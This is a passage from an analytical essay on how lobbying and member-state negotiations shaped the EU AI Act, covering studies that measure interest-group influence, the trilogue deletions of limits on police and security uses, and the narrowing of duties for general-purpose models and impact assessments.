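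The choice of baseline matters even more when studying whether provisions survive. Suppose a parliamentary committee first backed a duty at 90, and the developer's lobbying brought it down to 40. The developer would still score −40 and count as a loser, even though it removed more than half of the duty, because the formula compares the law with no law. Measured from the committee's draft, the developer would score 90 − 40 = 50 and the safety group 10 − 60 = −50.

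### Business against citizen groups

Dür and colleagues applied the measure to 70 proposals that the Commission made between 2008 and 2010. In 95 interviews, Commission officials named the disputed issues in each proposal and placed everyone's position and the outcome on the scale. This produced 1,043 positions on 112 issues, held by 461 organisations. Business accounted for 651 of the positions. The researchers checked 251 of the placements against what groups had written in consultations and found close agreement.

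Citizen groups, meaning groups that promote interests unconnected with their members' jobs, scored 25.2 on average, against −1.8 for business. They gained on 65 percent of issues, and business gained on 39 percent. A gap of about 20 points remained after the researchers controlled for factors such as media attention, technical knowledge and each group's distance from the Commission's position.

Business did better in quieter settings:

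| Average score | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| High conflict between groups | −8.7 | 28.1 |
| Low conflict between groups | 9.6 | 15.8 |
| Parliament legislates jointly with the Council | −2.6 | 30.8 |
| Parliament is only consulted | 23.6 | 14.1 |

The researchers explain the overall result by who wants change. The Commission likes to propose new rules, partly because they extend its powers, and citizen groups usually want the rules as well. Business tends to defend the status quo, but most Commission proposals become law in some form.

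They accept that bargaining between the institutions might have produced the same laws without any lobbying, but argue that luck would not favour one type of group so consistently. This is only partly convincing, because citizen groups would be lucky repeatedly if the Commission wanted more regulation for its own reasons. Controlling for the Commission's position reduces this problem but does not remove it.

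More than a third of the business actors wanted exactly the status quo, so the best score they could get was zero. This doesn't fully explain the business disadvantage, which held up when the researchers dropped all such cases.

This evidence weakens the claim that business usually gets its way because it is rich. It does not test whether an extra million euros helps a group get its way, because the data contain no lobbying budgets. The closest measure is the number of staff, which was available for slightly more than half of the groups and made no significant difference. The study also starts when the Commission publishes a proposal, so its scores would miss any effect money has on whether a proposal appears or on what its first draft says.

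### How far the result carries to AI

The AI Act resembles the cases in the study where business did worst, because Parliament legislated jointly with the Council and the conflict was intense and public. Compared with having no Act, companies that wanted no binding rules lost. That outcome is consistent with the study, but companies could also have removed a good deal from the Act before it passed.

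Many detailed AI clauses more closely resemble the low-conflict cases, because few citizen groups lobby on details such as the terms of an outside test. On the 39 issues where no citizen group lobbied, business averaged 7.7. The old data therefore give some reason to expect that a testing duty will survive in principle but that its terms will be weakened.

In the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the Commission proposed to loosen the rules, industry wanted the change, and citizen groups defended the existing law. If those who side with the Commission in favour of change tend to win, as the study's main explanation holds, the same theory that predicts gains for citizen groups in 2008–2010 predicts gains for business here. The study therefore does not prove that citizen groups have the upper hand in Brussels. Its sample is also old, contains no AI law, and leaves out most proposals that the press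 ignored.

### Matching lobby papers to legal text

Another approach is to look for lobbyists' wording in the amendments. The GDPR is the best-studied case because lobby papers leaked while Parliament was working on it. In 2013 the website LobbyPlag compared the papers with members' amendments, and an early count found 64 cases of identical text, according to The Daily Dot. LobbyPlag also rated more than 3,100 committee amendments by their effect on privacy, judging 1,263 weaker than the Commission's text, 943 stronger and the rest neutral.

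Hildén (2019), in *The Politics of Datafication*, tested whether the copied wording lasted by running plagiarism software over the leaked papers and the text that Parliament finally adopted. The software looked for shared phrases of at least six words. The overlap was low. The highest match, 16 percent, was with a digital rights group's paper. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham), a business lobby, reached 12 percent, but when Hildén read the matching passages, he found only one close enough to count as copying. Most of the rest were stock phrases that the Commission had also used.

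So he traced ideas instead of words through each version of the law. Some of his results:

| Idea | Promoted by | Commission | Parliament | Council | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties that vary with the level of risk | AmCham and others | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Unambiguous" consent | Microsoft, AmCham and others | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lighter rules for data under a pseudonym | AmCham, Yahoo and others | No | Yes | No | No |
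| Employee co-determination | Trade unions | No | Yes | No | No |
| Privacy as the default setting | Consumer group and data regulators | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the third row, members from two party groups, sitting in different committees, tabled the same definition of pseudonymous data, identical to AmCham's. The idea reached Parliament's position but failed in the negotiations. An investigator who looked only for matching text would have found real copying but wrongly concluded that it shaped the law. The risk-based approach survived through the Council without similar copied amendments in Parliament. Hildén found that when Parliament and the Council disagreed, the final text usually followed the Council, which fits Laloux and Delreux's word counts. But one test that Microsoft proposed and only Parliament adopted did reach the law's explanatory preamble.

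He also describes how Edward Snowden's June 2013 revelations of mass surveillance by US intelligence worked against the lobbying by helping members of Parliament who wanted strict privacy rules. The Council changed its position much less. Lobbying, the scandal and governments' ordinary preferences all influenced the text.

A match between a lobbying paper and an amendment does not show where the wording originated. LSE's *Seeing the unseen* (2020) used similar software to map how interest groups copy from one another, so the paper that matches an amendment may itself be a copy. Marco Maas, who set up LobbyPlag, told The Independent that one German member did not know where the wording of his amendment came from.

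Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, compared position papers from 2,558 lobby groups with speeches and amendments from the 2014–2019 term. They used language models to summarise the texts, looked for similar views, and tested the resulting links against public records of retweets and meetings. Their best method scored 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They note that a link means similar views and does not show that the lobby changed anyone's mind.

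Both methods have a gap in their coverage of deleted provisions. Hildén's document of Parliament's amendments did not include omissions. Suresh and colleagues left out amendments that add or remove a whole article, including those that delete a provision outright, because the language models invented explanations for them.

Work on the AI Act is at an earlier stage. Loehr (2022), in *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics*, used computer text analysis to study interest groups' influence on the Act through the public consultation, two years before the law was final. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) draws on 857 submissions from 2020 and 2021. Only 348 contain both free text and numerical ratings of the group's concerns, and researchers need both to check a computer's reading of the text against the group's own ratings. The paper also raises the possibility that business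 associations exaggerate their worries in public, which would make their submissions a poor guide to what they would accept.

For the 2026 amendment, campaign groups compared the proposed changes with industry's positions by hand. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) sets the Commission's proposals to change the AI Act and privacy law beside lobby papers. In *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), The Good Lobby counted seven of eight proposed changes as close to industry's positions.

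Some pairs of demands and changes are strikingly similar, but the campaigners began with the changes and then looked for demands that resembled them. Large lobbies make many demands. BusinessEurope, a general business association, published almost 140 requests for deregulation in 2026, and a list that long will match something. A fairer test would start from the full list of demands and count how many succeeded. It would include failures, such as the pause Meta wanted in the implementation and enforcement of the whole AI Act.

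### Proving that lobbying removed a clause

One of the seven matches shows what a stronger case would need. In late 2025 the Commission proposed deleting the duty to list self-exempted systems in the EU database.

For lobbying to explain a change to a clause, the demand must reach the drafters before they make the change, and the clause must not already have been at risk. Here, DigitalEurope and Dot Europe, two associations whose members include large technology companies, made the request in submissions on the planned package before the proposal appeared.

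A deletion leaves no wording to compare with a lobbyist's request, so a match depends on how specific the request was. A general complaint about red tape fits any deletion. Dot Europe asked that companies that justify an exemption under Article 6(3) not have to register, which is almost exactly what the Commission proposed. DigitalEurope wanted to abolish registration altogether, but the Commission's proposal did not go that far.

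A participant, an email or a draft then has to confirm the link between the lobbying and the text. *The Influence of Interest Groups in the European Parliament* (Rasmussen 2012) traced four EU laws with the help of 144 interviews. Rasmussen became interested in the subject after a member tabled an amendment that still carried the logo of the company that had drafted it. Such direct evidence is rare. Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence to clients and officials have reason to deny it, so matching accounts from opposing sides are much stronger evidence than a single account. No witness has come forward about the database duty.

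The case is weakest at the last step, ruling out other explanations. The Commission was cutting paperwork in ten packages, from farming to chemicals, and might have dropped the duty anyway. An investigator could check whether it also cut similar duties that no lobby had attacked. If it did, lobbying probably was not decisive. Without that check, the evidence supports the claim that industry asked for the deletion and the Commission then proposed it, but not that the Commission proposed it because industry asked. In any case, Parliament and the Council put the duty back.

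## Deletion: limits on police, migration and security uses

National governments vote on EU law themselves, so they do not appear in the EU's lobbying register. They also negotiate the clauses that would restrict their own police, border guards and intelligence services, and several of the AI Act's strictest safeguards were removed in those negotiations.

### Opponents with a vote

A company that dislikes a clause needs a participant in the negotiations to object to it. During the AI Act talks, France and Germany took up the complaint that the rules would hurt domestic start-ups such as the French firm Mistral, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. Such a sponsor can trade away the company's objection for something it wants more. An interior ministry can write its objection directly into its government's instructions, and any concession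 is then the government's own loss.

In November 2022 France's representative told the other ambassadors that the exclusion of security and defence from the Act "must be maintained at all costs", according to *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), which is based on more than 100 internal Council documents. Eight other governments later backed France. The Council passes most laws by qualified majority, and four or more governments representing over 35 percent of the EU's population can block a law. The nine countries hold about 43 percent, so they could have blocked the whole Act over this one point.

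Governments also had less to lose than Parliament on these clauses if the talks failed. Without an Act, police would have carried on under data protection and national law, with no EU ban on live facial recognition. Parliament's negotiators wanted the bans, so they had little reason to abandon the talks over them. They kept some leverage because Spain, which held the Council Presidency, wanted a deal before the 2024 European elections.

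Twelve days before the final trilogue, the Presidency sent ambassadors a note, the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). In it, the Presidency acknowledged the "very limited flexibilities of the Member States" on banned practices and proposed accepting only a few of Parliament's additions. It also proposed keeping almost all the exceptions for police, which were spread over nine articles. The Presidency was more willing to compromise on other issues. For example, it told governments that they would have to accept some form of fundamental rights impact assessment to get a deal.

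The order of the negotiations is consistent with this. Baccini (2023) reported in *22 hours not enough* that, after 22 hours, negotiators had agreed in principle on rules for the models behind tools like ChatGPT but not on police uses. An official who was present told Maggiore and colleagues that negotiators first turned to the bans at six in the morning, after a night of talks.

Police forces also tried to influence their own governments. The European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior police officers, lobbied over the Act's definitions, facial recognition and exceptions for police. *Automating Authority* (Jones and Lanneau, 2025), a report for the civil liberties group Statewatch, quotes an internal EU planning document that credits the Board with having "triggered important changes in the Council position". The document comes from a body that works closely with the Board,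 so it may overstate the Board's influence. The campaign would not have appeared in a lobbying register.

### Three clauses, four texts

| Clause | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police | Ban with exceptions | Ban with wider exceptions | Ban without exceptions | Ban with three exceptions and prior authorisation |
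| Emotion recognition | No ban | No ban | Ban for police, borders, workplaces and education | Ban for workplaces and education only |
| Uses outside the Act | Military | Military, defence, national security | Military | Military, defence, national security |

**Live facial recognition** compares the faces of people in a public place with a database while they are still there. The Commission proposed to ban police from using it, with exceptions. Parliament removed the exceptions in June 2023, and the final deal restored similar ones, according to *Political agreement on AI Act*, a summary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The Act's text, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, bans police use "unless and in so far as such use is strictly necessary" for one of three purposes: searching for missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing a terrorist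 attack or a specific and imminent threat to life; or finding suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Parliament lost the complete ban but secured stricter limits than the Council had proposed. The text that the Council presented during the last trilogue, published in Henning's *The Member States' Wish List*, listed 19 kinds of crime, and the final law lists 16. In an emergency, the Council wanted to give police 48 hours after starting to request authorisation, and the final law gives them 24. The Council would also have let them start before assessing the effect on fundamental rights, but the final law lets them postpone only the registration of the system. One change loosened the limits by allowing an independent administrative body to authorise a search in place of a court.

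France, Italy and five other governments asked for a longer list of crimes. Greece demanded an explicit exclusion for prisons and border zones. The Act's preamble does leave prisons and border control out of the definition of a public place.

**Emotion recognition** software infers a person's feelings from biometric data such as facial expressions or voice. The Commission did not propose banning it, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. Parliament wanted a ban in four settings: law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. The Presidency's note offered to accept the ban "only at the workplace and in educational institutions", and the final law adopted that limit, with an exception for medical or safety reasons.

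This clause is the closest thing in the Act to a controlled comparison. Negotiators kept the ban for employers and schools but deleted it for police and border agencies. The technology and the doubts about whether it works were the same in all four settings, and the main difference was who would have to stop using it.

The comparison is flawed, though, because governments employ millions of people and run most schools, so the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools limits them too. They also accepted a ban on building facial recognition databases by scraping images from the internet, which applies to police as well. Governments therefore don't always use their Council votes to protect their own freedom of action. They seem more likely to do so when a powerful ministry wants to keep the particular tool. Employers may also have resisted the emotion recognition ban less because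 they had little use for the technology.

The police and border uses still faced some regulation. The Presidency proposed listing the practices it would not ban as high-risk systems, and emotion recognition ended up on that list. Police got a further exception and do not have to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them.

The Commission's proposal excluded only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes, and the Council added exclusions for defence and national security. In its November note, the Presidency reported that Parliament appeared unable to accept the Council's wording. It suggested a compromise in which the Act would respect governments' powers over national security and a separate sentence would exclude military and defence systems. The text that Henning published follows this plan and excludes systems used "exclusively for military or defence purposes".

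The adopted exemption, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, covers systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Parliament had resisted the reference to national security, but it returned some time between the Council's compromise and the published law, either in the last hours of the trilogue or in the weeks of drafting that followed. A source in Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that this battle "was one of the toughest and we lost it". The AI Omnibus left the paragraph unchanged.

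A clause that respects national powers leaves a court to decide, case by case, whether a rule intrudes on them, whereas a clause that excludes every system used for a given purpose removes the rule as soon as that purpose applies. The exclusion also covers private contractors, since it applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". A system that a firm sells to civilians falls outside the Act when somebody uses it for national security, according to the preamble text that DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, reproduces.

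### Palmiotto's study

In *The AI Act Roller Coaster*, Palmiotto (2025) tracked where protection for fundamental rights rose and fell as the Act moved through the legislative process. She used process tracing, a method that reconstructs a single case step by step and looks for evidence of what caused each change. The trilogues were the pivotal stage. Parliament raised protection overall, but the Council had the most decisive influence on law enforcement, migration and national security. Palmiotto attributes this to governments' reluctance to cede authority to the EU in areas they see as central to national sovereignty.

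Her finding about who prevailed is easier to confirm than her explanation. The successive texts show what each institution wanted, and the three clauses above fit her account. But governments might have resisted simply to keep useful tools, and the Council documents contain signs of both motives. France's demand to exclude security "at all costs" was about authority. Spain's ambassador defended predictive policing, which tries to forecast who will commit crimes, as "an important tool". Spain was chairing the Council at the time, and it and the Netherlands were the only member states that admitted to using predictive policing.

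A government that mainly wants to protect its authority may accept a limit if national law imposes it, while one that wants to use the technology will resist the limit wherever it comes from. The final law partly accommodates both, since police can use live facial recognition only in countries that pass a law allowing it, and any country may set stricter rules.

Parliament was also not united against the Council. Henning, citing reporting by Euractiv, writes that Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, seems to have supported the Council's demands for a while. So did Iratxe García Pérez, who led the Social Democrats in Parliament and whose party governed Spain. Brando Benifei, the other lead negotiator and also a Social Democrat, opposed them. The digital rights group Access Now complains in *Human rights protections…with exceptions* (2023) that even Parliament had been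 reluctant to ban the most dangerous systems used on migrants. Those safeguards were never in the text, so they were not deleted in the trilogue.

### The governments' case and its critics

The governments' legal argument starts from the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". On this view, the exclusion only restates an existing limit on EU lawmakers' power. The treaties also treat policing as a special case for some countries. Ireland, for example, used its right to opt out of certain provisions on police and judicial cooperation.

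Governments also argued that police need these tools. In its note, the Presidency insisted that police must be able to keep using AI in "their vital work". France wanted officers to be able to search for someone by a badge or accessory that expresses a political or religious belief, if that person was involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. This is a serious argument for using AI to find a kidnapped child or a known attacker in a crowd, but a weaker one for emotion recognition, since many researchers doubt that the technology works. None of the statements that Maggiore and colleagues quote includes a solved case or a figure. The return of the facial recognition exceptions shows only that governments wanted them, although Mason Hayes & Curran infer from it that police genuinely need the technology.

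Access Now calls the Act's approach to fundamental rights two-tiered, because it protects people from emotion recognition at work but not at borders. In *EUs AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), Amnesty International criticises the exceptions to transparency duties for police and migration authorities. In *Packed with loopholes* (2024), published by the digital rights network EDRi, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law predicts that national security will become a "rights-free zone".

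The legal dispute is over who decides what counts as national security. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Maggiore and colleagues that the EU's Court of Justice had addressed this in 2020 and 2022 cases about telecoms companies that kept customer data. In her reading, companies that help with national security remain subject to EU law, and governments have to justify any use of the exception. If the court applies the same reasoning to the AI Act, the exclusion will cover much less than its wording suggests. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker expects the exclusion to have little practical effect anyway, because national constitutions still protect people's rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, objects that constitutional oversight mostly starts after the violation.

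Governments keep their advantage after adoption because they also have to enforce the limits that survived. In March 2025 Hungary changed its law to permit live facial recognition against protesters, such as people attending Budapest Pride, and for minor offences. The change does not meet the Act's criteria, according to EDRi's *One year of the AI Act*, but EU lawmakers did not intervene.

### Frontier models and state interests

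A frontier-risk provision meets the same opponents whenever it would limit what a state can do with a powerful model. Military use is the clearest example, but the trilogue record offers little evidence on it because the Commission left military systems out of its first draft, so negotiators never fought over whether to include them. The Council added a national security exclusion that covered intelligence agencies' use of models.

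Other laws and treaties contain similar exemptions. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty excludes national defence and does not require countries to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law. The EU's regulation on the import and export of firearms, in the text published by the Council of the EU, exempts transactions between states. It exempts other state transfers only where applying the rules would prejudice a country's right to act in the interest of national security. That condition makes the exemption narrower than the AI Act's, which depends on the purpose alone.

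The Act's security exclusion has less effect on the duties of companies that develop models. It refers to "AI systems", while the exclusions for scientific research and for testing before release refer to "AI systems or AI models". On a plain reading, a developer that sells a general-purpose model to both the public and a defence ministry still owes the Act's duties for that model, even though the ministry's own use is exempt. The answer is much less clear for a model built only for an intelligence agency. No court has ruled on either case. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, has called for a separate EU framework with common criteria for classifying AI systems that have potential security or defence applications.

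A clause on government access to models could survive or be deleted, depending on whom it restricts. The AI Act gives the Commission the power to evaluate general-purpose models, which puts a burden on companies. Requiring a court order before an intelligence agency could demand a copy of a model would put the burden on governments, and nine of them have already shown that they would vote together to keep such matters out of EU law.

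## Narrowing: rules for general-purpose models and impact assessments

Companies have no vote in the Council, and most of the AI Act's duties on them survived the negotiations in a reduced form. Negotiators can make a duty bind fewer actors by setting a size threshold, sorting companies into tiers, exempting a group, or letting each company judge whether the rule covers it. They can also require less, for example by replacing a duty to prevent a harm with a duty to plan for what happens once it occurs. They used nearly all of these methods on the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

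### From no rules to two tiers

The Commission's April 2021 proposal put no duties on general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems by purpose, such as hiring or border control, and a model without a fixed purpose did not fit that scheme, according to Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

The Council's position of 6 December 2022 covered general-purpose systems only indirectly. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), the Commission would have studied the effects and then decided, in secondary legislation, how the high-risk rules should apply to these systems. The employers' association BusinessEurope opposed even the idea of broad rules for them because it thought such rules conflicted with the Act's risk-based approach.

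OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before the Council took that position. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the chatbot had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023 and that its popularity surprised EU legislators. Parliament had not yet settled its negotiating mandate, so it could respond. It adopted one in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. A new Article 28b put duties on the provider of every "foundation model", Parliament's term for a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. The text, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, made no exception for small developers or open-source models and required developers to comply before releasing a model.

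In the trilogues, negotiators moved towards tiered rules for foundation models. Wolters Kluwer's *A Deeper Look into the EU AI Act Trilogues* (2023) describes a version then under discussion in which ordinary foundation models would need documentation and a copyright policy. "High-impact" models would also face audits, risk assessments, incident reports and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

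France, Germany and Italy then turned against binding rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributes the U-turn to pressure from their domestic AI companies. In a joint paper in November, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, which an unnamed Parliament official described to Euractiv (2023) as "a declaration of war". Euractiv, which had seen the paper, reported that governments would introduce sanctions only after systematic breaches and a study of what had gone wrong.

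The three governments' main argument, which TechInformed quotes, was that AI's risks come from how people apply it, not from the technology itself. This is reasonable for many harms. A hospital and a games studio can build on the same model, and only the hospital's product can misdiagnose a patient. The argument is much weaker for frontier risk. If a model can help someone plan a large cyberattack, every product built on it may have that ability, and the firms building them usually cannot inspect the model's training or remove the ability.

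The pressure came partly from Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, start-ups that develop their own models. *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, a Social Europe article by Bram Vranken, a campaigner at Corporate Europe Observatory, describes the lobbying. Mistral put Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs with access to President Macron, in charge of its EU relations. O also helped start an open letter against the Act that 150 European companies signed. In October, French, German and Italian officials met technology firms to discuss industrial cooperation, and afterwards the German economy minister called for "innovation-friendly regulation", including for general-purpose AI. The heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft came to Europe to meet policymakers, and Google's Sundar Pichai met three commissioners in a single day.

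Vranken's account is good evidence that the start-ups had access and that the governments adopted a position that suited the start-ups. It does not prove that the lobbying changed the governments' minds, since a minister who wants a national AI champion might have reached the same view without it. The evidence on the US companies is weaker still, because Vranken's details about them concern meetings with the Commission, which, according to Taylor Wessing, responded to the governments' opposition with a weaker text that still had tiers.

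On 28 November the Spanish Presidency sent the other governments a compromise, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). In its covering note, the Presidency described the duties as "very limited". All general-purpose models would need evaluation, documentation and a copyright policy. Developers of "systemic-risk" models would also have to assess and mitigate large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. A model would normally enter this upper tier if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, or if its developer had used more than 10^26 floating-point operations to train it. Floating-point operations are single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers, and their count measures the total computing used in training.

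In the December trilogue, the negotiators lowered the threshold tenfold, to 10^25 operations. They restored adversarial testing, but only for the upper tier, and limited model evaluation to that tier too. The number of business users no longer moves a model into the upper tier automatically, though the European Commission can consider user numbers when it designates further models. The codes that the three governments wanted became a way for companies to show that they comply with the law.

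### What became of Parliament's duties

The table compares Article 28b with the duties in *Article 53* (European Commission), which covers all general-purpose models, and *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which covers only those with systemic risk.

| Parliament, June 2023: all foundation models | Final Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Identify, reduce and mitigate foreseeable risks | Assess and mitigate systemic risks; systemic-risk models only | Narrowed |
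| Evaluate the model with independent experts | Evaluate it, including adversarial testing; systemic-risk models only; no mention of independent experts | Narrowed |
| Ensure cybersecurity | Systemic-risk models only | Narrowed |
| Ensure predictability, interpretability and corrigibility | No such duty | Deleted |
| Check training data for suitability and bias | Describe the training data | Narrowed to disclosure |
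| Reduce energy use | Document energy use | Narrowed to disclosure |
| Give documentation to firms that build on the model | Same, but open-source models without systemic risk are exempt | Kept, with an exemption |
| Run a quality management system | No such duty | Deleted |
| Register the model in an EU database | No such duty | Deleted |
| Train generative models with safeguards against illegal content | No such duty | Deleted |
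| Summarise the copyrighted training data of generative models | Summarise all training content of every general-purpose model | Widened |
| (nothing) | Report serious incidents; systemic-risk models only | Added |

Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed". That is correct about the main dispute, since the law contains binding duties backed by fines. But most of the wording came from the Presidency's November compromise, which staff had drafted by merging the two mandates. Several clauses in Articles 53 and 55 repeat it almost word for word. Parliament had much more influence over whether to have rules than over what they should require, which roughly fits the earlier evidence on trilogues.

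For frontier risk, the losses at the bottom tier matter less than some of the losses at the top. Exempting a small developer from risk assessment changes little if its model cannot cause a catastrophe. But the final Act also dropped three of Parliament's demands on the developers of the largest models. They do not have to involve independent experts, Article 55 does not make compliance a condition of release, and the Act has no duty on corrigibility (how easily people can correct or stop a system). The corrigibility duty was the nearest thing in Article 28b to a rule on loss of control, but it required only "appropriate levels", which nobody had an agreed way to measure, so it might have achieved little even if it had survived.

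### Why the rules survived a blocking threat

France, Germany and Italy have about 47 percent of the EU's population, more than the share needed to block a law, but blocking also requires four governments. They might have found a fourth without much trouble, so the threat was serious, though less solid than that of the nine governments united on national security.

Parliament acted when it did because of ChatGPT. The Council's mandate came too early to reflect it, and Gstrein and colleagues regard Parliament's text as the first draft that took the new systems fully into account. The Council was already working on rules for general-purpose systems before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot was not the reason the EU had rules in this area. It also raised the stakes for opponents of the rules, since governments that had just seen a US company attract 100 million users had a new reason to protect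 their own start-ups. Public attention probably made it embarrassing to leave the best-known AI systems out of the AI Act, but its effect is hard to separate from that of Parliament's own determination.

Parliament's resistance looks like the better explanation for what happened in November and December. The quotation about a declaration of war is weak evidence, because an official who wants a concession has reason to sound immovable. The outcome is stronger evidence, since the governments asked for codes to replace law and got codes that supplement it. But Parliament also treated the ban on live facial recognition as a key issue and lost most of that fight a day later, so a red line was clearly not enough on its own.

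The opponents in the two disputes wanted different things. Interior ministries wanted to keep using a particular tool, and a ban with fewer exceptions would still have taken away some of that use. The governments that defended Mistral and Aleph Alpha mainly needed the heavy duties to fall on other developers, and the December threshold roughly achieved this. Verfassungsblog estimated in early 2024 that fewer than a handful of models exceeded it. Developers below the threshold had to provide only documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary, and those who published their models under an open-source licence had to provide even less. On this reading, the rules survived because they were narrowed. The sequence of drafts fits this explanation, although no negotiator has said publicly that this was the bargain.

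Another explanation credits the firms that build products on other companies' models. These firms have a concentrated interest in rules for model makers, because otherwise the whole burden of compliance falls on the product. A small company that sells a hiring tool cannot describe how a model works if the developer will not tell it. The Presidency wrote that both institutions wanted to share responsibility along the supply chain "more fairly", and Parliament added an article against unfair contract terms that larger suppliers impose on small firms. The final Article 53 also obliges developers to give firms that build on their models the information they need. These provisions are evidence of what lawmakers thought small businesses needed, but they do not show that small businesses decided the outcome in November. European industry was also divided, as the 150 signatures on the open letter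 show.

Lawmakers hoped to finish by the end of 2023, ahead of the coming elections, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023). This deadline helps explain why the parties reached a deal that week, but not why the deal included model rules, since it could equally have persuaded Parliament to drop them. It probably helped the rules survive only because a compromise text was already available when the final trilogue began.

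Parliament may also have accepted the police exceptions in return for the model rules, which came first in the talks. Just after the talks, Aida Ponce Del Castillo, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, noted in Social Europe's *The AI Act* that negotiators had dealt with 21 open issues in 36 hours and that it was unclear what they had traded. Without testimony from someone in the room, this trade remains a guess.

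### The threshold in 2026

The AI Omnibus left the threshold at 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood in late July 2026. The Commission must amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

The tier has become less exclusive. When the negotiators chose the threshold, it was roughly the amount of computing that outsiders thought OpenAI had used for GPT-4, then one of the most powerful models. Computing has since become much more plentiful. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, 1,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach the threshold, and 100,000 would need about three. Many more than a handful of models must now exceed it, but outsiders mostly have to estimate how many, because many developers do not publish how much computing they used.

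A fixed threshold also fits the Act's definition less well over time. The upper tier is for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Those models improve every year, so a developer can now cross the threshold with a model far less capable than the best ones. Better training methods also let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so the threshold can miss capable models, which is more worrying for safety. If the computation needed fell by two-thirds each year, a developer could match a 10^25-operation model three years later with about 4 × 10^23 operations, far below the threshold.

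The Act has remedies for models that the threshold wrongly includes or leaves out. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on its tested capabilities, users and access to tools. Both remedies take time and require evidence about the particular model, while the threshold applies immediately.

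Computing power is therefore now a poor measure of a model's capability, but it is still useful for deciding which developers to examine first. A developer knows its computing budget before training and cannot easily dispute the figure. Keeping the threshold fixed will become politically harder, though, because it covers more companies each year, including smaller ones, gradually widening rules that were acceptable in 2023 because they were narrow.

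### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The Act's rules on impact assessments concern deployers, the companies and public bodies that use an AI system in their work. Parliament wanted deployers of all high-risk systems, except those that help run critical infrastructure, to examine how a system might affect people's rights before using it. During the trilogues the Council offered three versions, all limited to public authorities. According to Wolters Kluwer, the governments argued that a separate directive on corporate due diligence would impose similar obligations on private companies. That directive had not yet become law.

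| | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Nearly all deployers of high-risk systems | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
| Checking that the use complies with fundamental rights law | Required | Cut |
| Effects on the environment | Required | Cut |
| Risks to marginalised or vulnerable groups | Named separately | Covered only by a general duty to consider affected groups |
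| Dealing with the harms | A detailed plan in advance | Measures to take if the risks materialise |
| If the deployer has no such plan | It must not use the system and must tell the authority | Cut |
| Consulting affected people | Involve their representatives and allow six weeks for responses; voluntary for small firms | Cut |

*Article 27* sets out the final list of who must do the assessment. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #6* describes the shift to measures for when risks materialise. Deployers still have to assess the specific risks to the people affected and send the results to a regulator. The EU's AI Office is to write a questionnaire to make this easier, and Mishcon de Reya reproduces the wording of that provision.

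The most important cut was the rule against using a system without a plan to mitigate its harms. Under Parliament's version, a bank that could not say how it would keep its credit-scoring model from disadvantaging a minority could not have used the model. Under the final version, the bank can use it once its assessment records the risk and what the bank will do if the harm occurs.

Unlike in the dispute over police tools, governments agreed to bind their own public bodies, but they fought to spare private companies. They accepted this probably in part because an assessment gives a ministry some paperwork, whereas a ban takes away a tool. The final scope lies between Parliament's position and the Council's, somewhat closer to the Council's. Parliament got two commercial uses added in which a wrong decision can seriously damage someone's finances.

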